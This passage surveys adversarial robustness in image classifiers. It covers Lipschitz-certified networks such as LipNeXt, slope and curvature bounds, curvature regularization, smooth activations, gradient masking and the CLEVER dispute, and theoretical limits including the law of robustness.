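Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the low accuracy of early networks to the loss function. With two classes, one score f is enough, and its sign determines the label. For a correct label y of +1 or −1, the cross-entropy loss is

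loss = log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f))

The factor τ, called the temperature, is 1 by default. An ordinary network can bring the loss close to zero by enlarging its scores, but a network with L at most 1 can't, because |f| is at most the distance to the boundary.

Suppose one image is correctly classified with y·f = 0.25, and another is misclassified with y·f = −0.05. With τ = 1, raising y·f to 0.05 for the second image corrects its label but lowers the loss by only 0.05. Raising y·f from 0.25 to 0.5 for the first image changes no label but lowers the loss by 0.10. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by pushing the boundary away from a correctly classified image than by correcting a misclassified one. With τ = 40, the same change to the second image lowers the loss by 2, while the change to the first has almost no effect.

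After tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a small convolutional network whose Lipschitz constant L was at most 1. The settings that maximize this accuracy don't give the largest certified radii.

As τ approaches zero, training maximizes the average of y·f, which counts the certified radii of misclassified images as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. Large values of τ favour accuracy on the training images, but the network can then overfit, much as an unconstrained one does. On CIFAR-10, they found that τ controls a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for a fixed network design. The target margin has the same role in a hinge loss, which penalizes any image whose margin is below that target.

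Part of the trade-off is geometric. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D, so a larger radius for one lowers the maximum for the other. Classifying an unusual cat correctly may shrink the certified radii of several nearby dogs so much that the training loss would be lower with the cat misclassified.

According to *LipNeXt*, the extra computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal limited the size of these networks, most of which had no more than 32 million parameters.

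### Certified accuracy today

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network labels correctly, and the percentage for which it also certifies a given radius. All the figures come from the LipNeXt paper, whose comparison includes Cayley (Trockman and Kolter, 2021), AOL (Prach and Lampert, 2022) and BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

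| Network | Parameters | Correct | Radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
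| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks trained without extra images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy on unaltered images and its certified accuracy at 36/255, but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and training with extra images more than made up for it.

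On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters labelled 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with extra images. For a radius of 1, the researchers trained another LipNeXt network of the same size with larger target margins. It labelled 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. Training for a radius about seven times as large lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

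Randomized smoothing also limits a slope, that of the transformed vote shares, and it still does better than LipNeXt at larger radii. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used it to certify 28% of images at a radius of 2, more than LipNeXt certifies at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, they certified 58% at a radius of 0.5 without extra data, more than the largest LipNeXt network certifies at a radius of 0.42 with extra data. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificate involves no sampling.

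The guarantee still depends on the software being correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, another certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced many adversarial examples within that distance.

The power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, can also cause false certificates. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, the validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

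### Slope in ordinary networks

A certificate requires a limit on the slope only near the input being certified. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees for individual inputs on this basis. If the difference between the top score and each other score has a slope of at most S within a distance R of an image, then no change smaller than both R and margin/S can alter the label.

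A local limit can certify a much larger radius than a global one. If the margin is 1 and the slope is at most 2 within a distance of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5, even if the slope reaches 50 elsewhere. A global limit of 50 would certify a radius of only 0.02. But S has to bound the slope at every point in the ball, not just at the image, because the slope may be much larger a short distance away.

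Conversely, if a margin m falls to zero within a distance r, the difference between the scores must have a slope of at least m/r somewhere. For the ordinary 56-layer network above, that slope is at least 10.2/0.07, or about 146. A linear classifier's scores can be equally steep even though its boundary is flat, so a steep slope is not evidence of a thin spike and can't show which of the two accounts of adversarial examples is right.

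Zhang and colleagues use the same limit to detect attacks on ordinary networks. If an attacker moves a correctly labelled image across the boundary with a change of length ε or less, the altered image is still within ε of the boundary, so its margin is at most √2·L·ε. Refusing every input with a margin that small catches every such attack. For ordinary networks, they replace L with a local estimate from a deliberately altered copy of the input, so the guarantee covers only some cases. On CIFAR-10 with a standard VGG16 network, their detectors refused every successful attack in the tests, and they could formally certify 62–82% of those refusals.

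The share of ordinary images that a detector refuses gives some idea of the ratio of margin to slope in such a network. At ε = 0.5, one of the detectors refused 93.6% of ordinary images. When the network was adversarially trained, the detector refused only 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of attacks. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made margins much larger relative to the estimated local slope.

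### Does a low slope cause robustness?

Image data, at least, don't seem to force networks to have steep slopes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. The distances between images with different labels were much larger than the changes researchers usually allow attackers to make.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if all classes are at least 2r apart. One such classifier scores each class by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest possible image in that class. Each score changes by no more than the input does. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays correct. They also constructed neural networks that were both accurate and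 robust on some of the datasets.

The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. The classifier's scores use every possible image of each class, but training provides a limited sample, and two unseen images with different labels may be closer together than any such pair in the sample. A network also needs enough parameters to represent a function like this.

Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, explain why adversarial training should reduce local slopes. For a small enough change, the loss is roughly its value at the original image plus the effect of its gradient. If an attacker can change each entry by up to ε, the worst loss is about

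ordinary loss + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of the gradient)

Minimizing the first part orients the decision boundary, while the second part penalizes a steep loss near the training images. They find a similar split in TRADES, another form of adversarial training, which keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds a penalty when small changes to an image alter the network's output.

We should therefore expect low slopes and robustness to correlate across training methods, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. These methods change the boundary's position and the scores' slope together. If training moves the boundary from 0.1 to 1 away from an image and leaves the margin the same, the average slope between the image and the boundary falls to a tenth of what it was. The lower slope and the greater distance then describe the same change. Slopes can also fall because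 all the scores have shrunk, which doesn't make the classifier more robust.

Dividing the margin by the slope removes the effect of scale, but it also almost guarantees that the result will correlate with robustness. When scores change at a constant rate, the margin divided by the slope of the score difference is exactly the distance to the boundary, so the ratio and robustness are the same quantity.

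Hein and Andriushchenko provide better evidence by penalizing slope directly. Their method, Cross-Lipschitz regularization, discourages rapid changes in the differences between class scores. Compared with other forms of regularization, it increased both the guaranteed distances and the size of the changes that attacks needed, with similar accuracy on unaltered images. The larger changes needed for attacks matter most, because a penalty on slope could improve the guarantees merely by tightening the bound.

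## Limits on curvature, and surfaces that only look smooth

A penalty on slope often acts only at the training images themselves. The loss can be flat there and still rise steeply a short way off. Suppose the loss at distance r from an image is 50r² higher than at the image. The slope at the image is zero, but the loss is 1 higher at a distance of 0.14. Ruling this out requires a limit on curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes.

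### A bound from slope and curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) worked out how slope and curvature limit the adversarial distance. A two-class classifier is wrong once the loss passes a threshold, which for cross-entropy is log 2 (about 0.693). Let c be the gap between this threshold and the loss at the image, g the slope of the loss there, and ν its largest upward curvature in any direction.

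A change of length r can raise the loss by at most gr because of the slope and by another ½νr² because of the curvature. The label can't change until these add up to c:

gr + ½νr² ≥ c

Solving for r gives

adversarial distance ≥ (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

The table shows this lower bound for c = 1.

| Slope g | ν near 0 | ν = 1 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
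| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.073 |

When the curvature is near zero, a slope ten times smaller gives a bound ten times larger. But when the curvature is ν = 100, reducing the slope from 1 to 0 raises the bound only from 0.13 to 0.14.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived an upper bound by considering an attacker who moves in the direction of greatest curvature. The formula is the same, except that g becomes the part of the slope in that direction. The two bounds are equal if the gradient points in exactly that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. If g = c = 1, ν = 10 and the cosine is 0.43, the adversarial distance is between 0.36 and 0.41.

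Both bounds assume that the curvature stays constant near the image. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.5), the loss has a slope of 2.13, a curvature of 6.11 and a gap of 0.139. The formula gives 0.06005, slightly more than the true distance of 0.06, because the curvature increases on the way to the boundary.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proved a version that is a guarantee. It applies to the difference between two scores and requires ν to be the largest curvature within a distance R of the image. They could only estimate this maximum by sampling. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the resulting robustness estimate was larger than one based on slope alone for 82% of images when the attacker aimed for the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the attacker aimed for a random class.

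*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper bound on the curvature of a whole network from its layers, without sampling. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

### Adversarial training straightens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a trained CIFAR-10 network 20 more passes of training on adversarial examples. Before and after, they measured the curvature of the loss in all 3,072 directions around 100 test images. The scores of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so their curvature at a single point is usually zero, and the researchers instead measured how much the gradient changed over a short step. At first a few directions had very high curvature, and the extra training reduced it sharply. In the slices they drew, the decision boundary also became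 flatter and moved farther from the image.

When the loss surface is nearly straight, an attack that takes one step along the gradient lowers accuracy almost as much as one that takes many steps. With changes of up to 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they penalized curvature directly and trained without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalizes the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away, in a direction where the loss usually curves most. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 (changes up to 8/255) and a ten-step attack on SVHN, a set of house-number photos (up to 12/255).

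| Network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

CURE recovered between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Later tests with stronger attacks roughly confirmed this. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured robust accuracy of 37.6% for CURE and 44.5% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When they trained both kinds of network themselves, with a smooth activation function, the figures rose to 45.4% and 48.8%.

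Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to lower curvature. But CURE doesn't isolate curvature, because a network can also reduce the penalty by making all its gradients smaller, which shrinks the differences between them in proportion.

### Penalizing departures from a straight line

Qin and colleagues used a measure that doesn't assume constant curvature. They used the gradient of the loss at the image to predict the loss nearby as a linear function, then found the largest gap between the predicted and actual loss within the allowed distance. For any change to the image within that distance, the loss can't rise by more than the predicted change in loss plus this gap.

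They used it to explain why adversarial training can fail when the inner search takes only one or two steps. Using fewer steps saves time because each one takes an extra pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way labelled about 84% of ordinary images correctly but 0.0% under a strong attack, and the gap was about 10. With four or more steps, the gap fell to about 0.1 and accuracy under attack rose to 46%. After training with one or two steps, the loss was so jagged that a short search rarely found the errors, so training had stopped correcting them.

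Local linearity regularization penalizes both the gap between the loss and its linear approximation and the rise in loss that the gradient predicts. On CIFAR-10, the larger network trained with this method kept 52.8% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training. Switching from a strong attack to the strongest one lowered the regularized network's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 5.5.

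On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the method reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It needed two search steps instead of 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7. However, the ImageNet tests covered only 1,000 images and didn't include the paper's strongest attack. At 16/255, accuracy under attack was about 6% with either method.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness that can occur in one-step adversarial training.

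### Straight and steep, or straight and gentle

These results can be reconciled with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument was about steep linear scores, in which many small weights add up, but a linear function can also be gentle. In the first table of this section, a loss with almost no curvature has an adversarial distance of 0.1 if its slope is 10, and 1 if its slope is 1. Adversarial training makes the loss both less curved and less steep.

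Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated the two effects. They divide the curvature of the loss by its slope, so that shrinking all the gradients no longer counts as straightening. To lower this relative curvature, they replaced ReLU with a function that contains an adjustable number β:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

The activation function is practically the same as ReLU when β is very large, and it approaches the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero. Training adjusts β in each layer and penalizes large values. Other constraints limit how much each layer can stretch its input.

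The table shows their averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column gives accuracy under an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

| Training | Slope | Relative curvature | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
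| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

The low-curvature network has a steep slope. Its relative curvature is about a quarter of the ordinary network's, but its accuracy under attack is only 2 points higher. A penalty on slope, which also lowered curvature, added more than 23 points. CURE also more than halved the slope, which probably explains much of its success.

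Curvature matters more as the attacker's limit r grows. Adding the low-curvature design to the slope penalty improved accuracy under attack by 0.8 points at a limit of 0.05 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. This matches the second-order bound, in which the slope's contribution grows with r and the curvature's with r².

But even 0.2 is small compared with 1.74, the largest ℓ2 length that the usual ℓ∞ limit allows if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a relative curvature of 25, the gradient could change by its own length within a distance of about 0.04, so even the least curved of these networks is close to linear only very near the image.

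Srinivas and colleagues prove a limit on how much the loss can rise when the curvature is low. This doesn't establish their claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness, because a classifier can be robust even where its loss has high curvature, if the loss curves downwards.

Qin and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on the gap alone, without the part for slope, and it kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack. Straightness alone hardly helps, but they show that for cross-entropy, under an approximation, a small gap also forces the slope to be small. The loss levels off as it approaches zero, so it can't stay both steep and straight for long. Penalizing bends in the loss therefore partly penalizes steep scores. The two-pixel classifier, for example, has perfectly straight scores but a curved loss, and doubling the scores would quadruple the loss's curvature at the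 boundary.

### Smooth activation functions

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that this jump weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients both to find adversarial examples and to adjust the network. They call a function smooth if its slope changes continuously.

They first kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of a smooth substitute, parametric softplus, in the backward pass. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 4/255, and tested it with 200-step attacks.

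| Where training used the smooth function | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for adjusting the network | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The finished networks in this table all use ReLU, so the gains come from better training rather than a smoother network. Using parametric softplus in the network itself raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. Better gradients therefore account for about two thirds of parametric softplus's total gain. The best smooth function tested, SiLU, reached 42.3% under attack and 69.7% on ordinary images.

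Other smooth functions also differ from ReLU in that they respond to negative inputs. Xie and colleagues ruled this out as the cause by testing a smooth function that, like ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input. It still reached 40.3% accuracy under attack. When they changed ELU's adjustable parameter so that the function had a kink, accuracy under attack fell by 7.9 points. It fell by 0.5 points with a version of ELU that stays smooth at the same setting.

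On CIFAR-10, three smooth functions improved robustness, two of them by 0.7 and 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU reduced it significantly. Networks with these two functions also made more errors on the training images, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the training settings didn't suit them. According to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), another study confirmed that a smooth function improves on ReLU.

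*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as adversarial training continues. This was also true of low-curvature functions that aren't smooth, so the kink itself may not be the main problem.

### When a flat loss hides a close boundary

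Low slope and curvature at the test images don't prove that a network is robust. Multiplying both scores of the two-pixel classifier by 100 leaves the boundary 0.06 from the image (0.6, 0.5). But the softmax now gives "bright" a probability within 10⁻¹³ of 1, so the loss at the image is almost zero and almost flat. Its slope there falls from 2.13 to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and its curvature almost vanishes too. The second-order formula then gives an adversarial distance of about 7,700, although all images lie in a square with sides of length 1. Nearly all the curvature is now in a narrow strip along the boundary.

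A loss surface only looks smooth if it is flat where someone measures it but the decision boundary hasn't moved. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail because the flat loss gives them no useful direction, even though misclassified inputs are nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, a term that covers any case where the gradient is useless for finding adversarial examples.

Defensive distillation is the best-known example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on another network's output probabilities, using a modified softmax. On one network, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. A margin of 69 is enough to shrink gradients that much, since e⁻⁶⁹ is about 10⁻³⁰.

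In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that distillation had only enlarged the numbers entering the softmax. After Carlini and Wagner corrected for this and made two other small changes, a standard attack made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images in a digit recognition task. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

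The problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The creators of all nine claimed that their defenses could withstand attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defense's design makes inevitable. Some of these seven included steps with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others added randomness, which made any single gradient misleading, or ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded.

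Athalye and colleagues used attacks suited to each design and reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six defenses and to 55% for the seventh. The two defenses that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

A gradient can also be useless because the loss is too rough, as in the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two search steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found the same problem in a newer defense, whose loss surface was "extremely 'spiky'" and full of local minima where a search gets stuck. These spikes are in the graph of the loss, not in the error region, so smoothing the loss alone would make the errors easier to find without moving them further from the inputs.

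### The dispute over the CLEVER score

Attacks give only an upper limit on the adversarial distance, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower limit without running an attack. The score is the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate. To estimate that constant, CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points near the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the steepest slope.

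Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. This barely changes the network's behavior, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

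CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very short, steep ramps. The constant is then finite, but the sample can still miss the ramps. He added that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that the CLEVER score is a tool for designers, who know about any rounding step and can ignore it when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking didn't inflate the score. They also noted that CLEVER uses the network's outputs before the softmax, which avoids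 the kind of flatness that distillation creates.

The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about, but not with masking that nobody has noticed. CLEVER's random sampling can also miss thin spikes, for the same reason that random noise does. If a wrong score rises steeply only inside a bar that is narrow in 20 directions, random points around the image will almost never land there, and the estimated slope will be too low.

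### Checks for real smoothness

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. The table lists them as checks, along with two others, running more attack steps and plotting the loss. The last example comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022). Percentages are accuracy under attack.

| Check | Result if the smoothness is real | Example |
|---|---|---|
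| Run more attack steps | Accuracy levels off | Xie and colleagues, SiLU network: 48.7% after 5 steps, 42.7% after 50, 42.3% after 200 |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do at least as much damage | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, extra adversarial training: 61.0% after 1 step, 56.9% after 20 |
| Attack without gradients | No more damage than with gradients | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, CURE: 44.5% without gradients, 41.1% with them |
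| Allow larger changes | Accuracy keeps falling | Xie and colleagues, SiLU network: 42.3% at 4/255, more than 25 points lower at 8/255 |
| Remove the limit on changes | Accuracy reaches zero | Xie and colleagues, SiLU network: already zero at 16/255 |
| Try 100,000 or more random changes | No errors that the gradient attack missed | – |
| Plot the loss against the size of the change | A nearly straight rise | *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*: the loss rises linearly |

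Failing a check is strong evidence of masking, but passing is weaker evidence of robustness. The random-search check is especially easy to pass, because random changes rarely cross even a nearby, flat boundary. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defenses mask gradients without showing those signs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to compare networks without a new attack for each one.

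Certificates from randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits don't have this problem, because they don't rely on an attack failing. For example, enlarging the scores flattens the loss but doesn't change a Lipschitz certificate.

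## What smoothness costs in accuracy, data and model size

Classifiers with the guarantees described in the last few sections are less accurate on unaltered images, as LipNeXt's results on ImageNet illustrate. Perhaps no classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. Alternatively, such a classifier might exist but need far more parameters than current networks have, or training might fail to find it.

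Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Other theorems appear to contradict this. Some show that most inputs lie close to an error whenever a classifier is imperfect, and others show something similar for any classifier.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of classifying inputs by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. The obvious solution is to compare the input's length with 1.15, which always gives the right answer and withstands every change shorter than 0.15.

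Their theorem covers classifiers that are wrong on a small share μ of the inner sphere. However the errors are arranged, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. The proof goes as follows:

1. Among all regions that cover a share μ of the sphere, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a plane. It is therefore enough to work out the distance to a cap.
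2. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, because the d squared coordinates add up to 1. A cap with share μ therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d above the equator.
3. For the same reason, nearly all points lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator, so this height is also roughly the average distance to the cap.

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area stays within 11.5 degrees of the pole, and a point on the equator is 1.27 from the cap's edge. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area reaches to within 6 degrees of the equator, and the average distance from a point on the sphere to the cap is about 0.10. If the cap contains the points a classifier gets wrong, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles that average distance.

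A flat boundary cuts a cap off a sphere, so the theorem predicts nearby errors even when there are no spikes. Errors in thin spikes would be even closer. Gilmer and colleagues compared the theorem's limit on distance with results from 60 networks of three designs, trained on 500-dimensional data with anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For every network whose error rate they could measure, an attack that searched along the sphere found errors about as far away as the limit allows.

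A flat decision boundary does not fit a more accurate network as well. This network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and made no errors on 10 million random points from the inner sphere, yet the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. If the boundary were flat, it would cut off a cap at that distance containing about one point in 35,000, and the sample should have included nearly 300 errors. The error region must therefore narrow or curve away. Gentle curvature in hundreds of directions could explain this as easily as a thin spike.

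### Are photographs spread out enough?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on the error rate. They assume that a class is spread over a sphere so that no point is more than V times as likely as it would be under an even spread. They also assume that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the sphere. Call a point safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no point within ε, measured along the sphere, gets another label. The share of the class that is safe is at most

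V × √(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

This is because the other labels cover at least half of the sphere. Of all regions that large, a half-sphere covers the least area after expanding by ε, and in high dimensions even that is almost the whole sphere. Multiplying the small uncovered fraction by V allows for a class that is concentrated there.

With d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1,000, at most 0.013% of the class is safe. With V = 10 million, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem. If two classes on this sphere are at least 0.2 apart, the same argument shows that they can't both be spread out, because one must occupy less than a seven-millionth of the sphere, which makes its V very large.

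Shafahi and colleagues also count any alteration that changes the classifier's label as adversarial, even if the altered input really belongs to the other class. For spread-out classes that touch each other, some of these label changes would be correct.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy part of a cube rather than a sphere. For a class spread evenly over the cube, the corresponding bound implies that at most 0.03% of inputs are safe from ℓ2 changes of length 1, regardless of the number of pixels. The bound is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. At the usual maximum change of 8/255 per pixel, its simplest version gives no information, even for an evenly spread class.

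Images in an evenly spread class would look like random noise. In real images, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so each class is concentrated in a tiny part of the cube. Adding pixels doesn't necessarily spread the images out. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the height and width exactly doubles both the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier and the ℓ2 norm of every image. But ordinary networks were easier to attack on the enlarged digits, which must be due to a weakness in training.

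Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have almost the same number of pixel values. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. The result fits their theorem, but tests on these networks alone can't show how robust the best possible classifier would be.

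Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the error rate explains vulnerability on MNIST. They placed a boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that the half-space beyond it contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from them. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors could therefore be about five times as far away at that error rate.

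They also placed a boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The half-space beyond it contained only 0.01% of the digits but was an average of 0.084 away from them. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. Both error regions have flat boundaries, but the second contains a hundredth as many errors as the first and is nearly 80 times closer.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a limit that applies even to perfect classifiers. Suppose two classes are equally common, and some inputs from one class can each be paired with an input from the other that is at most ε away. An attacker can turn the first input in a pair into the second. A classifier can give the second input only one label, so it must be wrong about one of the two under attack. If 20% of each class can be paired this way, every classifier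 has an error rate of at least 10% under attack.

Dohmatob contrasts this result with theorems that depend on ordinary errors and counts Shafahi and colleagues' theorem among them, but its proof uses only the limit on how concentrated a class is. The pairing argument gives little reason for pessimism about image datasets, because hardly any pairs would form at the usual attack limits in the datasets that Yang and colleagues measured.

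### The law of robustness

A robust classifier may exist and still be too complicated for a network of a given size. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's universal law of robustness (2021) relates the size of a model to its Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels so closely that its mean squared error is below the noise level by a margin ε. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant, its Lipschitz constant L is then at least

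ε√(nd/p)

The inputs here have a typical length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. With one parameter per image (p = n), √(nd/p) is √d, or about 55. Reducing it to 1 takes p = nd, about 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes roughly n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

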